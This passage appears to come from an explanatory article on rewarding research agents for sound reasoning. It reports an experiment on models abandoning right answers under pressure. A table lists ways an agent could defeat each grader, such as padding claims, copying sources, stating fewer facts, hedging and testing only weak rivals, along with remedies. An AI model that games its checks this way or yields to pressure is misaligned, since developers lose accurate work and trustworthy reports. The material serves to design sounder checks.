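| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The penalty for staying wrong is deliberately small. When the researchers raised it to 0.4, the model corrected fewer errors and abandoned more right answers.

They tested the method on questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. The table gives averages for the larger of two models.

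| Version | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| ReCrit's reward | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| ReCrit's reward and a separate model that settles the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model change its answers more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with almost no net benefit. ReCrit's reward increased useful corrections and reduced harmful changes. The full system, which adds a separate model, had the best final accuracy, but it gave up right answers more often than the original model did. This was true in all six combinations of model and subject. A developer who mainly wants an agent to defend sound conclusions might therefore prefer the version without the separate model.

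Computing the reward requires knowing which answers are right, and Xu and colleagues say that open-ended tasks would need stronger judges. The comments also contained no scientific argument, so the experiment tested whether a model gives in to pressure, not whether it can recognise a detailed objection as mistaken.

### How an agent could defeat each check

Optimisation finds the easiest way to raise a score, which may not be the way the developer intended. Researchers have seen some of the behaviours below in training, while others are only plausible.

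| Check | Way to defeat it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Share of claims with support | Add many trivial claims that are easy to support | Conjecture |
| Citation quality | Copy text from sources word for word | *DR Tulu* gives this as an example of reward hacking that its added rubric items can suppress |
| Number of supporting sources | Cite many pages in the hope that some will help | Conjecture, though Zhang and colleagues count only 20 cited pages to prevent it |
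| Rubric of separate facts | Find facts that satisfy items but don't bear on the answer | Observed by Zhang and colleagues |
| Critic of factual errors | State fewer facts | Observed by Wu and colleagues |
| Critic of conclusions | Hedge every conclusion | Conjecture for training, though instructions to calibrate claims led one agent to list options without choosing |
| Test of alternative explanations | Test only weak rivals | Conjecture |

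Some of these have simple remedies. Grading only the main conclusions makes trivial claims useless, and deducting marks for irrelevant citations discourages padding.

Hedging is harder to prevent, because a penalty for unsound conclusions gives the agent no reason to conclude anything. Suppose the grader adds $v$ to the score for a definite conclusion and the critic never flags a vague one. A definite conclusion then costs $Lf$ on average if it is sound and $Lt$ if it is not. An agent that can tell the difference does best by stating its sound conclusions and dropping the others only if

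$$Lf < v < Lt$$

With the invented numbers from before ($L = 0.4$, $t = 0.6$) and a false-alarm rate $f$ of 0.1, the reward $v$ discourages both hedging and overclaiming if it is between 0.04 and 0.24. If $f$ is 0.5, $v$ has to be between 0.20 and 0.24. Below the range, the agent hedges everything, and above it, the agent also states its unsound conclusions. The width of the range is $L(t - f)$, so false alarms make a suitable reward harder to find.

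An agent that chooses which explanations to test can choose weak rivals. The memory paper's author, for example, could repeat both runs to rule out chance and still not test whether extra computation explains the result. A developer could have a separate critic choose the rival explanation, as RLAC's critic chooses which fact to check, and reward the critic only when a new experiment supports that rival. This would work for extra computation, because a control run can settle the question. For the claim about planning, the reward would still depend on a judge's opinion of what the benchmark measures.
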